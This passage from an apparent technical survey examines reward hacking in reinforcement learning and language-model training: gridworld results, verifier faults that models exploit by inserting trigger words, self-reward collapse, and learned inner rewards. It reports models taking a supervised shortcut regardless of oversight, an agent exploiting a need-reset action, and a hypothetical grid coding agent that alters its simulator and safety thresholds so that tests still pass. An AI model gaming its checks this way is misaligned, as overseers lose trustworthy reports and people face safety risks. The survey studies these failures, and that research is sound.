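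On the largest grid, trap visits fell by 93.6% compared with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, but the average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes the drop in reward to the agent avoiding the traps' false rewards. But an agent that stood still would avoid the traps too, so trap visits don't measure how well the agent did its task.

The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where uncertainty is greater. The experiment was designed to make this true. Two of the three simulated annotators were drawn to the traps, one of them erratically, and the third was not, so they disagreed about the traps. Real annotators may agree on a mistake, and the assumption could then fail.

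The formula also fails for negative values, because more uncertainty is guaranteed to lower the score only when values are positive. For example, an action with an average of −10 and the same large spreads scores −3.3, which is higher than the −4.2 of a well-understood action with an average of −5.

### What happens as the agent becomes more capable

In the three-state example, an agent that acts at random earns more true reward than one that maximises the proxy perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this is typical of capable agents with a fixed *consequentialist* objective, one that judges only outcomes. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward r* over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy r̂. The agent learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

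Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over. V̄ is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a proxy unrelated to the true reward. They assume that V̄ is close to zero and far below V₀, since such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

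Their main theorem says how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best unrelated proxy. D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages.

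A simplified version shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the agent will be able to reach only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. The outcome that scores highest on the proxy in each group has to be safe, so the designer must provide information about all 1,000 groups.

If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. With V† at 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Their conclusion therefore requires acceptable outcomes to be extraordinarily rare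 among those the agent could bring about.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The model also assumes that maximising an unrelated proxy is much worse than acting at random, so the theorem does not prove this.

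In the paper's more mundane example of a catastrophe, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a major blackout. Engineers could correct this reward once they noticed the problem, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

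A further theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, concerns limited agents. Such an agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is uniform over the best uninformed policies and λ controls how hard the agent optimises. Provided that those policies sometimes differ in quality, then for any information limit above zero there is a proxy within the limit, and some value of λ, that beats V₀. So a proxy that would lead a fully capable agent to catastrophe can still help a restrained one. The theorem doesn't tell the designer how to find that λ, and restraint also gives up some of what a capable agent could achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the objective might reduce this loss. They also leave open whether the theory applies to systems that train for a limited time and then run unchanged, as most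 current ones do.

### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small environments that give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for the intended behaviour. In Absent Supervisor, for example, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, but should avoid the tile either way. The two deep reinforcement learning agents they tested learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores.

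In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models released in 2025. The prompts showed the grid, identified the agent's symbol and listed the available actions, but didn't explain the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives the average observed reward, then the hidden score.

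| Environment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Off-switch | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

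In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut across the forbidden tile whether or not the supervisor was there. Nobody had told them the tile was forbidden, so this is weak evidence of deliberate gaming. In Boat Race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A good hidden score could be an accident. In the off-switch environment, where the agent should not disable a tile that may shut it down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

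The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, a method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two. After training on Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned them an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero.

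Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration, because the models settle on the first profitable strategy they find. They tried finer-grained credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer record of past moves, but none helped. A small bonus for varied outputs made no difference on these tasks, and a larger one made the outputs incoherent.

However, their figures suggest that exploration is only part of the problem. Qwen3-235B-Thinking received an observed reward of 24.1 for completing laps in Boat Race, barely more than the 22 for going back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut does give a higher reward when the supervisor is absent, so a model that explored thoroughly would still have a reason to take it.

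Poor exploration is a better explanation in Island Navigation, where the visible reward matches the hidden score. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode quickly and avoided further step penalties. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead.

All the training runs included a small KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but the gaps still appeared. This is a weak test of the approach Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, because the penalty compared outputs rather than places visited and the original models were poor at these tasks.

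## Language models trained on imperfect or self-made grades

Developers train language models to reason by having them attempt many mathematics and programming problems. A *verifier*, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong, supplies a reward of 1 or 0. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests.

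*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers' mistakes. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example when the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language model verifiers accept a response that consists of a single colon.

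### How wrong marks weaken the update

GRPO, the training method from the gridworld experiments, compares a group of answers to the same problem. It makes each answer more or less likely depending on the sign of its *advantage*, which is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

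The *false-negative rate* (FN) is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and the *false-positive rate* (FP) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose these are 10% and 20%. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. In general,

average reward = FP + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

Subtracting the group average removes the FP term, which is the same for every answer, and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. If half the answers are right, the group average is 0.55 and a right answer scores 0.35 above it, which is 70% of the 0.5 margin it would have with a perfect verifier.

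Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, also changes the effect of grading errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantages of right and wrong answers then differ by J/σ. If only one answer in ten is right, this difference is 3.3 with perfect grading, 2.7 with a false-negative rate of 30% alone, and 1.4 with a false-positive rate of 30% alone. J is 0.7 in both cases with errors, but σ is larger with false positives because accepting wrong answers makes the rewards vary more.

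Rad and colleagues then derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, however small J is. If J is zero, p stays where it is, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a right answer can't start learning. In the paper's experiments on Python programming, accuracy did rise or fall according to the sign of J.

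In this theory, random errors slow learning without lowering the final accuracy. But real training runs stop after a fixed budget, so slower learning can leave the model less accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the grades had no errors.

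### Random errors and errors the model can trigger

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe, training raised the open model Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.82% to 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. The score still reached 72.02% when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4, so the tolerance also depends on the model.

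The equation assumes that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. But a model can learn to produce whatever feature makes a verifier accept wrong answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and added one known fault at a time. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each of two models answered correctly.

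| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No faults | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
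| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm here, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

When training rewarded either near misses or the word "Certainly", almost every answer soon earned 1, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. The "Certainly" models put the word in front of their normal working. The "python" models wrote code followed by an invented result, and training reinforced this until they could barely do the task.

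The value of J doesn't predict this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so J = 1 − FP can't be negative, and it is close to 1 as long as few answers contain the word.

Egashira and colleagues found two better predictors: how often the trigger appears in the model's initial answers, and whether the answers containing it tend to be right. They measure the second with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of those answers. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had similar conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers and the second in 5.9%. When the verifier accepted anything containing "reason step by", the model came to repeat its instructions, and its true reward fell to 0.02. When the verifier accepted "let me verify" instead, the phrase disappeared before the model could exploit it,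 and the true reward reached 0.89.

A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce less accurate models. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the resulting models were less accurate.

The artificial triggers resemble real faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used a language model as the verifier. In that run, 94.26% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the verifier accepted.

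### Rewards a model makes for itself

Many problems have no answer key, so some researchers let the model grade its own answers. With *majority voting*, the model answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1.

Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, most of the rewards can still be correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and 16 attempts give 5 four times, 7 twice, and ten other wrong answers once each. Because 5 wins the vote, the four attempts that gave 5 wrongly get a reward of 1, and the two that gave 7 wrongly get 0. The other ten correctly get 0, so 10 of the 16 rewards are right. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the votes were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

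The same experiment raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2. However, this model's gains are hard to interpret. In another study, rewarding it at random improved its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model could also reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that they were in its training data. Gupta and Joshi think the same issue could affect its AIME 2024 results. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

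*Confidence* rewards can be computed from a single answer. The reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words instead of spreading it over many. Both kinds of reward depend on the model's favoured answers being right more often than the alternatives.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards merely *sharpen* what the model already prefers. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the most common answer. If each round of training fully optimised the reward, the new probability would be

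p′ = mp / (mp + 1 − p),

where m is a number above 1 that grows as the KL penalty weakens. The odds of the most common answer are therefore multiplied by m each time. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, and m is 2. After four rounds, the wrong answer has a probability of 91% and the right one 5%. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that they approach the same end if the winning answer never changes and its probability keeps rising.

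They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards of this kind. Early on, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers. Later it collapsed, and even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run in which the proxy reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards fell from roughly 0.80 to 0.48 over about 260 steps.

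Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewarding average confidence per word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse failures, in which two models became more and more confident while their accuracy on validation problems fell to zero. Lu and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if the model is more confident in it than in at least three quarters of the other answers, judged both by the words it is surest of and by the words it is least sure of. This method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on 12 benchmarks from 39.2% before training to 45.3% at the end, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary confidence reward at its best checkpoint. The method still cannot detect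 mistakes that the model is confident about.

*Self-judging* can work better when an answer is easier to check than to find, as in the Countdown puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In experiments by He and colleagues, models wrote an expression and then checked it themselves. The share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered to above 0.5 while the true reward kept rising. The untuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, but the version tuned to follow instructions improved with both, from over 60% to over 80%.

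### Why wrong votes can give the right update

If self-reward only made a model more likely to give the answer it already favours, a wrong majority answer would stay wrong. He and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, and only three answers switched between right and wrong. But in another test, training on problems where the model's favoured answer was mostly wrong corrected its answers to two problems outside the training set.

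Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at the whole batch of problems. For each problem, training computes a *gradient*, a direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. It then adds up the gradients of the whole batch and makes one adjustment that affects every answer. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and the combined adjustment still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

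Wrong votes therefore matter mainly if their effects add up. Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority voting into two parts:

G(vote) = (1 − s) G(true) + M.

Here G(true) is the update from the true answers. The number s is the *shrinkage*, which shortens the step much like a lower learning rate. M is the *misdirection*, which is at right angles to G(true) and turns the step away from it. If each mark is flipped at random with probability ε, s averages 2ε, leaving a factor of 1 − 2ε, which equals J when both error rates are ε.

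Misdirection shrinks relative to the true update when errors on different problems are unrelated. Let B be the number of problems and ε now the share with a wrong majority. Let ρ be the average cosine between the gradients of two problems, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point the same way. If the errors are as long as the true gradients, the size of M relative to G(true) is R, where

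R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ(error)] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ(true)].

Suppose a quarter of the majorities are wrong and ρ(true) is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.29 for a batch of 100 and 0.035 for a batch of 10,000. R falls because unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the sum of the true gradients eventually grows in proportion to the batch size. If the errors were as aligned with one another as the true gradients are, R would fall only from 0.35 to 0.25 over the same range, and would not go below 0.25 at any batch size.

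For Qwen3-4B before training, ρ(true) was 0.022 on problems with a correct majority, while the errors from majority voting averaged at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues also compared the updates directly on five models. Much of each gradient is specific to its problem, so even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different problems. The table shows how well the true updates from two halves of the data agreed, and how well the vote update from one half agreed with the true update from the other. The last column estimates the cosine between the average vote and true updates, corrected for the choice of problems. Sampling error can push this estimate above 1.

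| Model | True and true | Vote and true | Corrected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97–1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94–1.07) |

These figures exclude problems the model always got right or always got wrong, because the true update on those problems is zero. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer on problems the model always got wrong. With every problem included, the corrected cosine for Qwen3-4B stayed at 0.99, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

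A further test held the error rate fixed and changed only which marks were wrong. With 20% of the marks flipped at random on Qwen3-1.7B, the corrected cosine stayed at 1.01. When the flipped marks were those of the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29, and with 31% flipped this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. A confidence reward adjusted for length reached 0.97 because it favours the same kind of answer on every problem, and a larger batch would not remove the remaining gap to 1.

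### Why the two kinds of training still diverge

Updates from votes and from true answers agree at any one step, but small errors can build up over many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once on votes and once on true answers, with the same problems in the same order. Before training, the majority of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with votes and 84.5% with true answers. The accuracy of single answers improved almost equally, by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true answers. Training on votes therefore mainly made the model give its most common answer more consistently, as the sharpening account predicts.

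Doubling the batch size did not close the gap. The errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The votes also had to come from the current model. At step 20, votes from the untrained model were nearly as accurate but produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes.

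The two accounts mostly describe different stages of training. Unrelated errors explain why training on votes can start well, and sharpening describes the eventual result. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, while the collapses that He and colleagues saw often took hundreds.

They disagree about small data sets. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, because the same errors add up. But He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong improved scores on other tests. This may be because a model trained on only a few problems soon gives the same answer to each one every time. All rewards in a group are then equal, so training stops changing the model before it does much damage.

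### How much outside checking is enough?

Occasional correct grading can prevent much of the harm. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier on every second step. The models usually still produced the trigger, but with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and had no effect on training, so the models learned only from the perfect one.

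Partial checks have also helped models that train on their own votes, according to Gupta and Joshi. One method rewards the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. Lean is reliable, but a language model must first translate the answer into a formal statement, and the whole process had a precision of only 84.5%.

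In another study, providing true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. A third study gave more weight to votes that an external tool supported. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right, yet the weighted vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same tool to discard answers made results worse.

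### Code and other subjects

Majority voting is hard to apply to code, because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four rewards based on its own confidence, and compared them with rewards from running tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the best confidence reward reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for test-based rewards. Scores for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and one fell to 9.3% by step 200.

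The models had learned to shorten their answers from about 7,300 tokens (words or parts of words) to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while the model that trained on tests still wrote about 5,300. The models' confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, so it became a worse guide to which programs worked.

Jin and colleagues also tried starting with confidence rewards and then switching to test-based rewards. Switching at step 50 gave 15.1% after 40 more steps, about as good as using tests from the start, but switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%. Confidence rewards could therefore save some testing early on if developers switch before the answers collapse, but they did not significantly improve the final result.

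Questions in subjects such as medicine may have no single right answer and no test that can check a response. A language model, the judge, often marks each response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. Among the criteria it newly marked as met, the share it marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, so accurate marking had not made up for what the rubric left out.

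## Agents that adapt their own reward to an outer objective

A language model that trains on its own grades has no outside score to show when those grades are wrong. A two-level scheme adds one. The agent learns from an *inner reward*, and its resulting behaviour is scored against an *outer objective*. If the score is poor, a search procedure changes the inner reward and the agent learns again. The designer then needs a reliable measure of good behaviour, but does not have to work out which reward will produce it.

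### Two nested searches

Let A(r) be an agent that learns from the inner reward r, let h be the full history of what it observes and does, and let F(h) be the outer score. The outer search looks for

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h comes from running A(r) in the environments of interest.

Inside this search, the agent runs its own search for a policy that earns a high return under r. If the outer score is one of the candidates for r, the best candidate can't do worse than the outer score, and it can do better if the agent is limited.

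Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, with a snack worth 1 point one move to its left and a meal worth 10 points three moves to its right. Eating either ends the episode. A long, empty side passage branches off from the cell just before the meal. The outer score is the value of the food the agent eats, and the inner reward adds a bonus b for each cell it enters for the first time. The agent looks only two moves ahead and heads for the larger total inner reward.

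| Bonus b | At the start: snack / two cells right | At the branch: meal / side passage | Outer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 3 / 4 | 12 / 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 21 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 0 |

With no bonus, the agent takes the snack because it can't see the meal. With a bonus of 2, it reaches the meal, and with a bonus of 20, it explores the passage until time runs out. An agent that looked three moves ahead would find the meal without any bonus, so the best inner reward depends on the agent as well as the task.

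### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues set out this *optimal reward problem* in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), developing an idea from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They modelled it on evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals also play and explore for no immediate benefit, which psychologists call *intrinsic motivation*. They asked whether searching for rewards that raise an agent's "fitness" would produce similar behaviour.

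In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when it was in the same cell. It planned with a model that treated its current observation as the whole state of the world, so it expected food where it had found food before. The researchers searched over rewards with two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current cell. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

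| Inner reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only, the same as the outer objective | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: weight 0.15 on eating, 0.99 on neglected actions | 408.7 |

Potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it leaves the best policy under the bird's faulty model unchanged. That policy performed poorly, and the bird needed a lasting reason to explore.

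A second experiment had two boxes of food in the corners of a grid. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized being hungry with a box open slightly less than other hungry states, so the agent practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

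In both experiments, the outer objective was a count of food eaten, which the researchers' program kept and the agent could not alter. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) describe this as splitting two jobs that a single reward usually does, so that the outer reward evaluates behaviour and the inner reward guides it. They also point out that searching for a better inner reward uses computing time that the agent could spend on planning. In earlier work they describe, an agent with little time per decision still did better when it divided that time between planning and improving its reward.

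### Learning how far to trust a hint

Testing thousands of rewards one by one is slow. Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) searched more efficiently with genetic programming, which evolves a population of small programs. Other researchers adjusted the reward by following the gradient of the outer score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such methods from 2010 onwards, including one from 2020 that learned how much weight to give a shaping reward.

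Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, apply the idea to designers' hints. The designer supplies a primary reward, such as 1 for reaching a goal, and an auxiliary reward that may or may not help, such as a bonus for getting closer. In one version, the inner reward is

f(s, a) + φ₂ × primary reward + φ₃ × auxiliary reward,

where the outer level learns the function f and both weights. It judges the trained policy by the primary reward alone, so it can reduce φ₃ to zero if the hint is harmful.

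The outer level adjusts a reward's weight by calculating how the change would affect the trained policy. Suppose that a policy is just a speed θ. The primary reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at a speed of 3, and the hint is −(θ − 5)², which is highest at 5. If both have a weight of 1, training settles on a speed of 4, where the weighted gradients of the two rewards cancel. From this condition, the method can calculate, without retraining, that a small increase in the hint's weight would raise the speed by half as much. At a speed of 4, the primary reward falls at a rate of 2 as speed rises, so raising the hint's weight lowers the primary reward at a rate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The outer level therefore reduces the weight until the hint has no influence.

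Ignoring every hint would also be safe, but the agent would learn slowly. The outer level therefore also learns the agent's discount factor, and its objective penalises high values. This favours inner rewards that lead a short-sighted agent to behave well, which requires them to give useful feedback quickly.

These methods protect the designer from a bad hint but not from a bad primary reward. If the primary reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants, the outer level will keep whichever hints help the agent exploit it.

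### Rewards discovered in 2025 and 2026

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write the inner reward. For each task, the model writes pairs of programs, one that computes the reward and one that selects what the agent observes. The system, LIMEN, trains agents with each pair, measures how often they succeed, and asks the model to improve on the better pairs. Each search tried 30 pairs and cost about $3 to $11 in language model use.

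The researchers then retrained the best pair for each task from scratch ten times. Agents succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on three grid tasks, 45% of the time when a robot arm had to follow a moving target, and 48% of the time when a four-legged robot had to withstand pushes. Evolving only the observations gave a success rate of 0% on the robot arm. Evolving only the reward gave success rates of 19% and 1% on the two harder grid tasks, so a good inner reward is of little use to an agent whose observations are in an unhelpful form. The outer objective was a handwritten test, such as an average error below 2 cm for the arm.

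When nobody can write such a test, people can judge the results instead. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) use human feedback to guide the evolution of reward code written by language models. The outer objective can also guard against overfitting. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains in one set of environments and the outer level scores it on a separate validation set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* describes a more conservative scheme that keeps the learned reward as close as possible to one engineers wrote.

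Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a discovered reward still works when conditions change. The agent had four "needs": to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and operate doors or boxes. Each need started at 0.5, fell when the matching event happened and could grow back. On every step the inner reward was the fall in

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

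where the h's are the needs and the w's are their weights. The agent trained on this plus the task reward. Two search methods each tried 120 settings of the weights, the relief from each event and the rate at which each need grew back. One drew settings at random, while the other, CMA-ES, concentrated on regions that had scored well. The outer score was the average success rate during training on two tasks with keys and doors.

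The table gives that score over 20 new runs per task. The search never used the last task. The handmade reward, from Metoyer's earlier work, had an extra advantage on that task because it counted only picking up keys and opening the locked door.

| Inner reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a bonus for novelty | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
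| Best from random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Handmade | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The discovered rewards transferred to the new task, but less well than a reward that singled out the events that mattered. Transfer to one new task is weak evidence that they would transfer in general.

Metoyer then gave agents with the CMA-ES reward an action that set all four needs to zero. On DoorKey, their score fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 for the task reward alone. Using the action at the start of an episode gave an inner reward of 0.64, the maximum possible total. Three of the needs never grew back under this reward, so keys and doors then gave no further inner reward. The agents collected an average inner return of 0.637 per episode, almost the maximum, while mostly failing the task.

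The outer objective was still correct here. A search that included the reset action would have given this reward a low score, and Metoyer recommends including such exploits when selecting a reward. This works for exploits the designer anticipates. An agent can also use the outer objective to keep adjusting its reward after deployment, when unexpected exploits appear.

### Silver and Sutton's proposal

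David Silver and Richard Sutton propose something like this for general-purpose agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that language models mostly learn from human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert doesn't appreciate.

They would instead use *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit, energy consumption and the strength of a material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion of it.

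No single signal would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, then adjusts the network. For example, if the fitness agent initially earns reward only for steps and its user reports being exhausted, this feedback could increase the weight the network gives to sleep.

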